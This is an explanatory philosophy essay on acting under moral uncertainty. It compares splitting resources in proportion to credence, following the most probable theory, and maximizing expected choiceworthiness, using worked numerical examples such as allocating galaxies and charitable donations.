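# Splitting resources across moral theories or backing the most probable one

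## What is the choice between splitting and backing one theory?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, not about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) introduce it in *Moral Uncertainty* with the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows every relevant fact about the nets and the children, but she does not know what to do because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

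Alice can divide her money, which isn't possible with many objects of moral choice. She could buy two nets and a cheaper dinner. Anyone who is unsure which moral theory is true can split a divisible resource in this way, but philosophers disagree about whether to do so. The main alternatives are to spend everything as the most probable theory recommends, or to spend it wherever the average value across theories is highest.

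The debate over how to act under moral doubt goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when Jesuit theologians held that a person may act on a permissive principle if it is at least as probable as the principle forbidding the act, while Jansenists told people to avoid anything with even a small chance of being wrong. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024), who recount this dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, date the sustained modern debate from a book Ted Lockhart published in 2000. The idea of splitting resources across theories entered the debate even later. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, complain that philosophers had hardly examined it, although philanthropists were already distributing billions of dollars in roughly that way.

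### A hundred galaxies

Suppose the people of a future civilization have 100 galaxies to allocate. After long reflection, they are 60% confident in moral theory A and 40% confident in moral theory B. The best use of a galaxy is to fill it with happy lives on theory A, and to leave it wild on theory B. A galaxy put to one theory's best use has no value on the other theory, and what happens in one galaxy doesn't affect the others.

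A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so their credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to one moral theory. If each galaxy put to A's use adds 1 to an option's choiceworthiness on A, putting all 100 to that use has a choiceworthiness of 100 on A, and dividing them evenly has 50.

These numbers are on an interval scale, like degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit, so only the ratios between differences are meaningful. Rating none, half and all of the galaxies at 0, 50 and 100 is the same as rating them at 10, 15 and 20, because on both ratings the second fifty galaxies add as much as the first fifty. In general, replacing a theory's choiceworthiness function CW with k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c, leaves the theory unchanged.

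On a linear theory, each additional unit of resources adds the same value, so the hundredth galaxy adds 1 point, just as the first did. On a satiable theory, a limited amount of resources achieves almost all the possible value. For example, the first ten galaxies might add 95 points out of a possible 100, and the next ninety only 5 in total. For now, we assume that A and B are both linear.

An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how large a difference in value on one theory is relative to a difference on another, for instance that a galaxy matters twice as much on B as on A. The interval scale makes such claims hard to justify. Multiplying all of B's numbers by two, or by a thousand, doesn't change what B implies about what to do, so those numbers can't settle how they compare with A's. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, likens the missing information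 to an exchange rate between currencies. His example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. If one unit of the average counts the same as one unit of the total, average utilitarianism will have almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate seems arbitrary to him.

### Three rules

My Favourite Theory is the rule of doing what the theory with the highest credence permits. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and Lockhart named it. Gustafsson, who once defended the rule and now rejects it, thinks it describes the behaviour of many people, who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. In the example, all 100 galaxies go to A's use, whether the credence in A is 0.51 or 0.99 and however much is at stake according to B. The rule therefore requires no exchange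 rate, which is a large part of its appeal.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted average choiceworthiness across theories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the credences, the expected choiceworthiness of an option x is

EC(x) = p₁ × CW₁(x) + p₂ × CW₂(x) + …

MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule for cases in which every theory has an interval scale and comparisons between the theories hold. Let *a* be the number of galaxies put to A's use, and let each galaxy left wild count for *s* on B, measured in A's units. Then

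EC(a) = 0.6a + 0.4s(100 − a).

With equal stakes, *s* is 1. Each galaxy moved from B's use to A's adds 0.6 to the total and subtracts 0.4, so the total is highest when every galaxy goes to A's use. That total is 60, against 52 for a 60–40 split. If B's stakes are twice as high, the same move adds 0.6 and subtracts 0.8, so every galaxy should go to B's use, for a total of 80 against 68 for the same split. At *s* = 1.5, every possible division scores 60, so the rule permits any of them. With two linear theories, maximizing therefore never requires a split and permits one only at *s* = 1.5, though satiable theories can change this.

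Proportional splitting is the rule of dividing resources among moral theories in proportion to one's credence in each, and using each share as that theory recommends. Kaczmarek and colleagues motivate it with Jane, who is giving away her fortune and can't decide between two theories. One favours deworming pills for distant children, and the other favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should fund both, in proportion to her credences. They add that the case suits the rule, since neither charity interferes with the other and the decision is high-stakes on both theories compared with the others Jane will face. For the galaxies, the rule gives 60 to A's use and 40 to B's, and like My Favourite Theory it needs no exchange rate. They concede that the rule gives no guidance when there is nothing to divide, as when someone must either push a man in front of a runaway trolley or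 refrain.

The table shows how many galaxies go to A's use and B's use under each rule, first in the original case and then with one change.

| Rule | Original case | B's stakes doubled | Credence in A is 0.51 | Credence in A is 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
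| Proportional splitting | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 51 / 49 | 49 / 51 |

In the last two columns, where the stakes are equal, a shift of two percentage points in credence moves every galaxy under the first two rules and two galaxies under the third. Some people find it absurd that such a shift would move every galaxy, while others see this as the ordinary result of a close decision reversing.

### What one should do given the truth, and what one should do given one's doubts

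Dividing the galaxies 60 to 40 is a mistake whichever theory is true, and the people dividing them know this in advance. If A is true, forty galaxies are wasted, and if B is true, sixty are. But "what should they do?" has more than one meaning, so this alone does not refute splitting.

The word "should" has at least two senses. The standard illustration is a medical case devised by Frank Jackson, given here with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A doctor has a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug will certainly bring partial relief, worth 90. Of two others, one will cure him completely, worth 100, and the other will kill him, worth −100, but she cannot tell which is which. Given the facts, she should prescribe the complete cure. Given what she knows, she should prescribe the safe drug, because its expected value is 90 and that of either gamble is 0, even though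 she is certain that it is not the best of the three.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a moral version. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If she gives Anne the whole vial, Anne has 50 units of welfare and Charlotte dies. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte has 100 units and Anne dies. If she gives each of them half, both have 49. Susan is certain about the drug's effects but not about how much a chimpanzee's welfare matters. She gives equal credence to the view that it counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's. Dividing the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but either alternative risks a grave wrong. The expected value is 73.5 for dividing the drug and 50 for each alternative.

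Philosophers call the first kind of verdict, which depends on the truth, the objective "should". Kaczmarek and colleagues call the second kind, which depends on the agent's moral and factual doubts, "super-subjective". All three rules are meant to guide people in this second sense, so the certainty that a split is objectively wrong does not by itself count against it. But Susan's case supports dividing the galaxies less than it may seem to. Her division loses 1 point out of 50 on one view and 2 out of 100 on the other, while dividing the galaxies 60–40 loses 40 out of 100 on A and 60 out of 100 on B, so someone can accept the conclusion about Susan and still think the galaxies should all go one way.

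Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that a person's moral doubts make this kind of difference. On their view, what someone should do depends on the true morality and her beliefs about the facts, not on her credences in rival moral theories. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) claims that moral credences are usually irrelevant to the second question, not that it has no answer. If A is true, the answer for the galaxies would be 100 to A's use, and the figures of 0.6 and 0.4 would not matter.

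Harman's main argument concerns blame. If moral beliefs settled what a person should do, then someone certain of a false morality would be blameless for acting on it. She gives the example of Max, who kills innocent people for a Mafia family out of a sincere sense of duty. Harman thinks that knowing he is killing innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy. Weatherson objects to the motive involved. He argues that good people care about the needy and about keeping promises, whereas adjusting one's conduct to one's moral credences requires a concern for rightness as such, which he considers a kind of fetish.

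MacAskill and colleagues answer the second point by saying that a decent person cares about both. On the first, they agree that certainty alone excuses nobody, but they distinguish a fanatic from someone like Susan, who weighed all the evidence she could get and still could not tell. Harman partly anticipates this by imagining a Max who has reflected as much as most people do and has listened to the arguments against him, and she blames him too. This probably does not settle the disagreement over blame, but Max's case is persuasive because it involves killings that almost everyone recognises as wrong. In the galaxies case, nobody involved knows whether A or B is true, so they cannot act on the advice to "follow the true theory". They still have to allocate the galaxies somehow, which is the main reason many philosophers keep asking the question.

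### What "splitting" can mean

"Splitting" covers several practices that can divide resources in the same proportions. One is hedging, where a single decision-maker, or a group whose members agree, divides resources because of doubt about which theory is true. The galaxy example, as described above, is a case of hedging.

If a hundred people instead owned the galaxies jointly, with sixty certain of A and forty certain of B, nobody would have any doubts to hedge. They might still divide the galaxies 60–40, because each owner has a claim to an equal share or because they would rather not fight. This would be sharing among people who disagree, justified by what they owe one another or can agree on.

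Diminishing returns are another reason to split resources, and they apply even without moral doubt or disagreement. A donor with £100 million might be certain that she should save as many lives as possible. The first £60 million spent on bed nets saves a life for every £4,000, but the cost then rises to £10,000 because the easily reached villages all have nets. Clean water saves a life for every £6,000, however much she spends. She therefore saves the most lives by spending £60 million on nets and £40 million on water, which splits her money between causes while fully following a single moral theory.

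The allocation in each case would change for a different reason. A powerful new argument for A might raise the single decision-maker's credence to 0.9, and proportional splitting would then change the use of thirty galaxies. Among the hundred owners, the same argument would change nothing unless it persuaded some of the forty. It would not affect the donor's choice, but she would shift her money if someone invented a water filter that saved a life for £2,000.

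## Why follow only the most probable theory?

Under My Favourite Theory, someone who is 60% confident in a moral theory acts as if she were certain of it. Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, arrives at this rule by considering an agent whose most plausible ethical system mildly supports an action that a less plausible system strongly condemns. Gracely thinks that ethical systems conceive of morality so differently that nobody can validly compare the strength of one system's support with the strength of another's condemnation, and concludes that the agent should act on the system she finds most defensible rather than hold back out of caution.

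### The exact rule, and two repairs

In Gustafsson's formulation, an option is a morally conscientious choice if and only if some moral theory permits it and the agent has at least as much credence in that theory as in any other. This definition covers ties between theories, but handles them badly. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, whose credence is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. Because the two views tie, the definition allows John to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, as the radical pro-life view permits, and to punish himself for it on Thursday, as the pro-choice view permits.

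A second flaw appears when the favourite theory is indifferent between options. Suppose a theory with 60% credence permits two options, and a theory with 40% credence permits only the first. The rule allows either option, even though choosing the first would remove all risk of wrongdoing and be no worse by the favourite theory's standards.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, repaired both flaws. When several theories tie for first place, the agent may not act on whichever of them she violated most recently, so John can't turn to the pro-choice view on Thursday after violating it on Wednesday. The agent follows the next most credible theory only when the favourite is indifferent, and so on down the list. For example, if seventy galaxies already held happy lives and theory A were indifferent about the other thirty, the repaired rule would leave those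 thirty wild, as theory B recommends. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the repairs work, though they think the rule loses its simplicity, and they raise a harder question about which views count as one theory.

### Consistency over time

Gustafsson and Torpman gave two main arguments for the rule. The first, which came from Gracely, was that it requires no intertheoretic comparisons. The second was that it keeps a person's choices consistent over time, unlike My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing whichever option is most likely to be right.

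The two rules agree when there are only two theories, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose a civilization has one galaxy left and could fill it with people, settle it sparsely or leave it wild. The civilization divides its credence among three theories that rank these uses differently.

| Theory | Credence | Best use | Second-best use | Worst use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 0.4 | Full | Sparse | Wild |
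| Moderation | 0.3 | Sparse | Wild | Full |
| Wilderness | 0.3 | Wild | Full | Sparse |

The civilization plans to fill the galaxy. Someone offers to leave it wild instead, in exchange for one star in every billion, which is a slight loss on all three theories but too small to change any ranking. A follower of My Favourite Option accepts, because wild is better than full on Moderation and Wilderness, which have a combined credence of 0.6. She then accepts a change from wild to sparse on the same terms, because sparse is better on Plenty and Moderation (0.7 combined). Finally, she accepts a change from sparse to full, because full is better on Plenty and Wilderness (also 0.7 combined). After the third trade she is back to her original plan with fewer stars, which is worse on every theory she takes seriously.

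Philosophers call such a series of trades a value pump. A follower of My Favourite Theory would refuse the first offer, because her favourite theory, Plenty, ranks a full galaxy first. She could still be caught in a value pump if her favourite theory ranked the options in a circle, but Gustafsson and Torpman would blame that theory rather than the rule of following it.

The value pump may not work on someone who foresees all three offers. If refusing an offer ends the series, she would accept the first and refuse the second, because accepting the second would lead her back to a full galaxy, and she thinks wild is more likely to be right than full. MacAskill and colleagues therefore think the value pump raises the separate question of whether people should look ahead and choose the best sequence of actions. Gustafsson thinks looking ahead doesn't solve the problem, and cites a money pump for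 agents with foresight that he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020.

Even if Gustafsson is right, the argument only favours My Favourite Theory over My Favourite Option. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate between theories gives each option a single score, so its rankings can't be cyclic. Defending My Favourite Theory against maximizing still requires Gracely's claim that no such rate is available.

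### Ignoring the stakes

The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with 49% credence that the members of a certain animal species matter morally. She can perform an act that would slightly benefit one human and massively harm those animals. If her most probable theory favours the act, My Favourite Theory requires her to do it, which the entry describes as reckless.

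Gustafsson gives a similar case with numbers. An agent has credence ½ + *e* in theory T1 and ½ − *e* in theory T2, where *e* is a positive number below ¼. She can go "up" or "down".

| Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory requires her to go up, because T1 is more probable and up is better on T1. If the two columns use the same unit, the expected value of going up is (½ + *e*) × 5 + (½ − *e*) × 1 = 3 + 4*e*, while that of going down is 4. When *e* = 0.1, going up has an expected value of only 3.4. It risks losing 3 points on T2 to gain 1 point on T1, although the two theories are almost equally likely.

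Gustafsson replies that the objection assumes a comparison of stakes between the theories, which is what is in dispute. T2's values of 1 and 4 could just as well be 0.1 and 0.4, because rescaling a theory's values doesn't change the theory. The difference on T2 is then 0.3, less than the 1 point at stake on T1, and going up has the higher expected value (3.04 against 2.56 at *e* = 0.1). Unless something determines how units on T1 compare with units on T2, nobody can say that the stakes are higher on T2.

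A critic might instead measure how much an option loses on each theory as a share of the most that could be lost in that choice. This seems to work for Susan, since dividing the drug evenly loses only a few per cent of the available range on either view. MacAskill and colleagues use her case to reject every rule that always picks an option that some theory ranks first, since no such rule would let her divide the drug. Gustafsson's case, however, has only two options, and the wrong one loses 100% of the range on either theory, so this measure gives no reason to go down.

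Another objection to the rule is that nobody treats factual doubt this way. A doctor who thinks a rash is 60% likely to be an allergy and 40% likely to be meningitis doesn't treat only the allergy. MacAskill and colleagues observe that defenders of My Favourite Theory can't appeal to an analogy with factual uncertainty. Gracely could answer that the doctor's possible outcomes all lie on one scale of harm to the patient, while rival moral theories share no such scale. That answer is fair if he is right, but both the objection and the reply depend on the disputed question of whether moral theories share a scale.

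### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson abandoned the rule in 2022 because of an argument that doesn't compare stakes across theories. In it, a person starts with a credence of ½ in each of T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in the theory it supports to ½ + *e*, where *e* is again below ¼.

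If the paper supports T1, she will face the choice in the table above. If it supports T2, up will instead be worth 5 on T2 and 1 on T1, and down will still be worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up in either case, because up is best on whichever theory has just become her favourite.

The expected value of this plan if T1 is true depends on the probability that the paper supports T1, given that T1 is true. This is more than ½, because she expects the evidence to point towards the truth more often than not. If *e* = 0.1 and we divide her credence into 100 equal parts, the paper supports T1 in 50 parts, and T1 is true in 30 of them. The paper supports T2 in the other 50, and T1 is true in 20 of them. So T1 is true in 50 parts in total, and the paper supports it in 30 of those, which gives a probability of 0.6, or ½ + *e*.

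On T1, always going up therefore has an expected value of (½ + *e*) × 5 + (½ − *e*) × 1 = 3 + 4*e*, and always going down has an expected value of 4. The situation is symmetrical, so the figures on T2 are the same. The table shows all four of her possible plans when *e* = 0.1.

| Plan | Expected value if T1 is true | Expected value if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always go up | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always go down | 4.0 | 4.0 |
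| Go up only if the paper supports T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Go up only if the paper supports T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

My Favourite Theory requires the plan in the first row, which is worse than the plan in the second row on both theories. Gustafsson thinks a conscientious person would never follow such a plan. His principle of theory-conditional plan dominance forbids following a plan when another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory in which the agent has any credence. Applying the principle requires no exchange rate between the theories, because each comparison stays within one column. Multiplying all of T2's values by a thousand would leave the first plan worse in both columns. So the defence that worked against the stakes objection, that the comparison is meaningless, doesn't work here.

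The loss occurs only if the paper is fairly weak evidence. At *e* = ¼, the two plans are equally good, and if the paper shifted her credence by more than that, always going up would be better on both theories. But a shift from 0.5 to 0.75 would be large for a single philosophical argument, so the usual shift is probably small enough for the rule to fail. The failure is milder than a value pump, since always going up may turn out well. If T1 is true and the paper supports it, she gets 5 instead of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the failure of My Favourite Option as even worse, because the cycle can end in an outcome certainly worse than an available alternative.

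The same thing can happen with the hundred galaxies. Suppose the civilization starts with even credences in A and B and expects an argument that will raise one of them to 0.6. If it can only fill each galaxy or leave it wild, My Favourite Theory does no harm by this test. The civilization puts all 100 galaxies to the use the argument supports, for an expected value of 60 on each theory, and it can't do better on both. Now suppose it could also settle galaxies sparsely, and a sparsely settled galaxy would be worth 0.8 on both theories, so that settling all 100 this way would be worth 80 on each. A follower of My Favourite Theory would still fill them all or leave them all wild, because neither theory ranks sparse settlement first, and would lose 20 points in expectation on both theories. How much harm the rule does therefore depends on whether good compromises exist.

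### Can the rule be rescued?

A defender of My Favourite Theory could turn to resolute choice, the policy of adopting a plan at the outset and keeping to it even when it no longer looks best. Before reading the paper, the agent splits her credence equally between T1 and T2. On each theory, the best plan is to go up only if the paper supports that theory. Neither theory permits always going up, so a resolute version of My Favourite Theory would rule that plan out.

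Gustafsson has two objections to this. First, if she settles on T1's plan and then reads a strong argument for T2, she has to go down, as T1 requires, even though she now finds T2 more credible, and ignoring moral evidence hardly seems conscientious. Second, the policy gives one moment special authority over all later ones, and he sees no reason why a plan's expected value at that moment should still matter once she knows more.

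Someone might also ask why she should evaluate plans before reading the paper, when she has no choice to make yet. Gustafsson answers by adding an initial choice between two copies of the whole problem. Whichever copy she picks, My Favourite Theory still requires her to go up every time afterwards.

A more technical doubt is whether to use the probability of ½ + *e*, which depends on what the paper probably contains given that T1 is true. One could instead ask what the paper would contain if T1 were true, which keeps the probability at ½. This wouldn't help My Favourite Theory, since always going up would then be worth only 3. Gustafsson also rejects this method because it would count against maximizing expected value even when comparisons between theories are sound. In his example, the paper raises the probability of one theory to ¾. Going up is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other,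 while going down is worth 2 and 6. After reading the paper, a maximizer goes up, for an expected value of 4 against 3. With the probability at ½, her plan seems to be worth 3 on each theory and the opposite plan 4. With the conditional probability, her plan is worth 4 and the opposite plan 3, which agrees with her choice.

Oddly, the paper's contents in the original case determine which options she will face. Gustafsson removes this feature in a longer version, where a separate 50/50 chance event determines the options. One option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, depending on the outcome of that event, and the alternative is worth 6 on both. A follower of My Favourite Theory takes the first option only when her new favourite theory values it at 7. Her plan has an expected value of 5 + 3*e* on each theory, compared with 6 for always taking the alternative. Her plan is therefore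 worse on both theories whenever *e* is below ⅓, even though her options no longer depend on what she learns.

### Other rules that need no exchange rate

My Favourite Option and the Borda rule fail as well as My Favourite Theory. At *e* = 0.1, going up has a 0.6 probability of being right whichever theory the paper supports, so My Favourite Option also requires always going up. The Borda rule, from voting theory, gives an option one point on each theory for every option it beats, subtracts one for every option that beats it, and weights the totals by credence. Going up scores 0.2 and going down scores −0.2, so the Borda rule also requires going up.

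Other rules set an exchange rate between theories using the options available in the choice. One rescales each theory so that the best option is worth 1 and the worst 0. The expected value of "up" is then 0.6, and that of "down" is 0.4. Variance normalization, which MacAskill and colleagues favour when theories aren't comparable, rescales the theories so that each one's values have the same spread around their average. With only two options, it also favours "up".

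These rules might do better if they took into account more than the two available options. Gustafsson considers including every possible option. But total utilitarianism has no best possible option, because a larger sum of happiness is always possible, so there is no option whose value can be set to 1. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting the possible options with a probability measure, but Gustafsson finds this unmotivated.

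The Borda rule and the 0-to-1 rescaling favour always going down if they include every plan that was available at the outset. But then the right choice after reading a paper that supports T1 depends on what the agent would have faced if the paper had supported T2. Gustafsson argues that a conscientious person would not let options she can no longer reach affect her decision.

He thinks the problem is general. Without a comparison between the theories, all anyone can say about the choice between up and down is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more credible. A conscientious person then seems to have no option but to follow the more credible one. She will therefore go up after either paper, which is the losing plan.

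A rule that permits either option whenever theories disagree wouldn't require the losing plan, but it would still allow that plan and would give almost no guidance. The argument also assumes that she must go up or down, with nothing to divide, so it leaves open whether proportional splitting fails a similar test. Christian Tarsney has proposed a variant of My Favourite Theory that first combines theories that can be compared with one another into groups, and then follows the most credible group. Gustafsson replies that his argument applies to this variant too, if T1 and T2 belong to different groups.

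Maximizing expected choiceworthiness passes the test, even with an arbitrary exchange rate, as long as the rate stays fixed. Let each point on T2 count for *s* points on T1, and let *e* be 0.1 again. After a paper supporting T1, going up gains 1 point on T1 and loses 3 on T2, so a maximizer goes up only if 0.6 is more than 0.4 × 3*s*, that is, if *s* is below ½. After a paper supporting T2, she goes up only if 0.6*s* is more than 0.4 × 3, that is, if *s* is above 2. No rate meets both conditions, so she never follows the losing plan.

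Gustafsson concludes that maximizing may be the best available approach even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. The only alternative he leaves open is that rationality requires certainty about morality, which he admits is little help to someone who is uncertain. With the original galaxies, the civilization could avoid his objection by using any fixed rate, but its choice of rate would also determine the allocation.

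## When does maximizing expected value itself recommend a split?

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness sometimes puts all of a divisible resource behind one theory and sometimes requires a split, depending on whether each extra unit is worth as much as the one before.

### The analogy with factual doubt

In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, the right option is the one with the highest probability-weighted average value. MacAskill and colleagues think the same rule should cover moral uncertainty wherever moral theories share a scale. Nobody thinks the right decision rule differs between doubts about biology, history and arithmetic, so an exception for morality would need a special justification. Christian Tarsney, whom Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, calls it "inelegant and undermotivated" to treat moral and factual uncertainty differently when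 nothing forces us to.

One possible justification is that moral truths are necessary truths. A coin has some chance of landing heads, but it makes little sense to talk about the chance that utilitarianism is true. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 and pay up to ten cents for the bet. They admit that standard probability theory can't represent this credence, because it gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. But people have reasonable doubts about mathematics, so probability theory needs repair whatever we think about morality.

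Their other example is Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have to do a lot of research into the nature of her uncertainty before deciding what to eat. MacAskill and colleagues find this implication bizarre.

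Proportional splitting faces a version of this problem. Suppose Sophie has £1,000 to give away and 60% credence that a charity for hens would do more good than one for people. If her doubt is moral, she would give £600 to the hen charity. But few people would tell her to match her gifts to her credences if her doubt were factual, and she might then give the hen charity everything. She therefore has to decide whether her doubt is moral or factual before she can decide how much to give each charity.

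Kaczmarek and colleagues have two main replies to the analogy. The first is that moral theories, unlike the outcomes of most factual gambles, may share no scale, as Gracely argued. They contrast absolutist deontology, which only permits or forbids acts, with scalar utilitarianism, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse, and it is hard to see what scale could fit both. This reply limits the rule's scope more than it refutes the argument, because MacAskill and colleagues claim the analogy only for theories that share a scale.

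The second reply applies even to theories that do. Kaczmarek and colleagues find looking for the best gamble much less attractive when the doubt is moral. They would rather look for the best compromise between the theories a person takes seriously, and they note that MacAskill once compared moral uncertainty to a society choosing on behalf of people with competing preferences. However, his book with Bykvist and Ord uses that comparison for theories that only rank options or that can't be compared with each other, and recommends maximizing expected value for the rest. The preference for compromise therefore rests mostly on intuition, and Kaczmarek and colleagues claim only that it leaves the question open.

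People also have intuitions in favor of splitting when they are unsure about facts, and those intuitions seem to be mistaken. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper by Lloyd that preceded the joint article, describes how investors' choices depend on which funds they are offered. Given four bond funds and one stock fund, many put four-fifths of their savings into bonds. Given four stock funds and one bond fund, otherwise similar investors often put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd agrees that this looks like a bias, and considers the worry that the same bias leads people to split between moral theories. He answers that his intuition about moral theories survives reflection far better than any intuition he has about splitting under factual doubt. That may be a good reason for Lloyd to trust his intuition, but it doesn't give someone who lacks the intuition a reason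 to reject the analogy.

### All or nothing with linear theories

Jane, who is giving away her fortune, can only maximize expected choiceworthiness if her two theories have comparable numbers, so Kaczmarek and colleagues supply some for the sake of argument. She has 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good through deworming as through soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. Let *d* be the percentage of her fortune that goes to deworming. The choiceworthiness of her donations is then

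first theory: 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d

second theory: d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d

and the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

Each percentage point that Jane moves to deworming adds 0.8 to the total, whether it is the first or the hundredth. She should therefore give everything to deworming, which scores 340, compared with 308 for a 60–40 split.

As with the galaxies, higher stakes on the second theory could move all the money to the other charity, but would almost never lead to a split. With linear theories the total is always a straight line in *d*, which is highest at one end unless it is flat. The same holds for any number of linear theories that favour different charities. A dollar's expected value is the sum of the good it does on each theory, weighted by the credence in that theory, and the charity with the highest expected value for the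 first dollar also has the highest for the last.

Kaczmarek and colleagues count this result against maximizing, because they think Jane should split her money. A maximizer could reply that part of the intuition comes from how real charities work. The soup kitchens in Jane's town can use only so much money, so the last part of a large fortune would feed fewer people than the first. But the calculation fixes the ratio at five to one for every dollar, and people who want Jane to split might no longer want it if they fully took that into account.

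With the hundred galaxies and equal stakes, a 60–40 split has an expected score of 52, compared with 60 for backing theory A. The split's expected score is 8 points lower, but it guarantees at least 40 whichever theory is true. A maximizer gives no weight to that guarantee because she considers only the expected score.

Even when the theories are linear, she can end up choosing a compromise, such as settling the galaxies sparsely when that is fairly good on both theories. But she treats every galaxy alike, because the reasons that make sparse settlement best for one galaxy apply equally to the others.

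### The split when returns diminish

Now suppose that each extra galaxy put to a theory's use adds less value on that theory than the one before. A maximizer who starts with all 100 galaxies in A's use will move some to B's use if the first few are worth enough on B. She stops when one more galaxy would add the same amount on either side, after allowing for her credences and the stakes:

p × k × (value of A's next galaxy) = (1 − p) × (value of B's next galaxy).

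Here *p* is her credence in A, and *k* is how much a galaxy matters according to A, divided by how much it matters according to B, when both uses have the same number of galaxies. If B's stakes are twice as high, *k* is ½.

To get a definite answer, we need to know how quickly returns diminish. Economists often assume that when a use already has *x* units of resources, the value of the next unit is proportional to 1/x^h, where a larger *h* means returns diminish faster. Such returns have constant elasticity, which means doubling the resources always reduces the value of the next unit by the same proportion. When *h* is 0, the theory is linear. When *h* is 1, doubling the resources halves the value of the next unit. Total value then grows as the logarithm of resources, so going from 10 galaxies to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

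Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of galaxies in A's and B's uses. If both theories have the same *h*, the condition above becomes

p × k / a^h = (1 − p) / b^h,

and rearranging it gives

a / b = (pk / (1 − p))^(1/h).

With logarithmic returns, equal stakes and a credence of 0.6 in A, the right-hand side is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so 60 galaxies go to A and 40 to B. At that split, the next galaxy adds 0.01 in expected value on either side, so the maximizer has no reason to move any. With 70 galaxies for A and 30 for B, the next galaxy adds 0.6/70, or about 0.009, if it goes to A and 0.4/30, or about 0.013, if it goes to B, so she should move some from A to B.

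The table gives A's share of the galaxies when the credence in A is 0.6.

| Rate *h* | Value of the next galaxy when the number in that use doubles | Equal stakes | B's stakes 2 times higher | B's stakes 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | unchanged | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | falls by 29% | 69% | 36% | 0.02% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | falls by half | 60% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 2 | falls by three-quarters | 55% | 46% | 11% |

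The maximizer's allocation stays close to all or nothing when returns diminish slowly. The faster they diminish, the closer it gets to an even split and the less it depends on her credences. At equal stakes, it also no longer jumps when her credence in A crosses one half. If that credence falls from 0.51 to 0.49, she moves only four galaxies when *h* is 0.5 and two when *h* is 1, whereas in the linear case she moved all of them.

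Someone who splits in proportion to her credences loses little when the stakes are equal, even if *h* isn't 1. At *h* = 0.5, backing A alone achieves 60% of the attainable value in expectation, compared with 72.1% for the best split and 71.8% for a 60–40 split. If B's stakes are 100 times higher, however, the 60–40 split achieves only about 64% of what the best split does. The last column also depends heavily on the assumption that anyone can know how the stakes on two theories compare.

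The two theories need not have the same returns. Suppose that each has 100 points at stake, but A is linear and B is satiable, with 95 of B's points coming from the first ten galaxies left wild. Each galaxy put to A's use adds 0.6 points in expectation. Each of the first ten left wild adds 0.4 × 9.5 = 3.8, and each one after that adds only about 0.02. The maximizer therefore leaves ten galaxies wild and puts ninety to A's use.

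| Division between A's use and B's use | Points if A is true | Points if B is true | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 90 / 10 | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 | 97 | 75 |

This is a much stronger case for splitting than the original one. The 90–10 division comes within ten points of the maximum on both theories. It barely depends on the exchange rate, since it remains the best division as long as B's total stakes are between about a sixth of A's and 27 times A's. It is far from the 60–40 division that would match the credences, because a small share of the resources achieves most of the possible value according to B.

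### How fast returns diminish in practice

Most estimates of *h* come from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that divides its grants among several "worldviews", or sets of moral and factual assumptions that favour different kinds of giving. It guessed that in causes like farm animal welfare, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. If that ratio held at every scale, *h* would be about 0.7.

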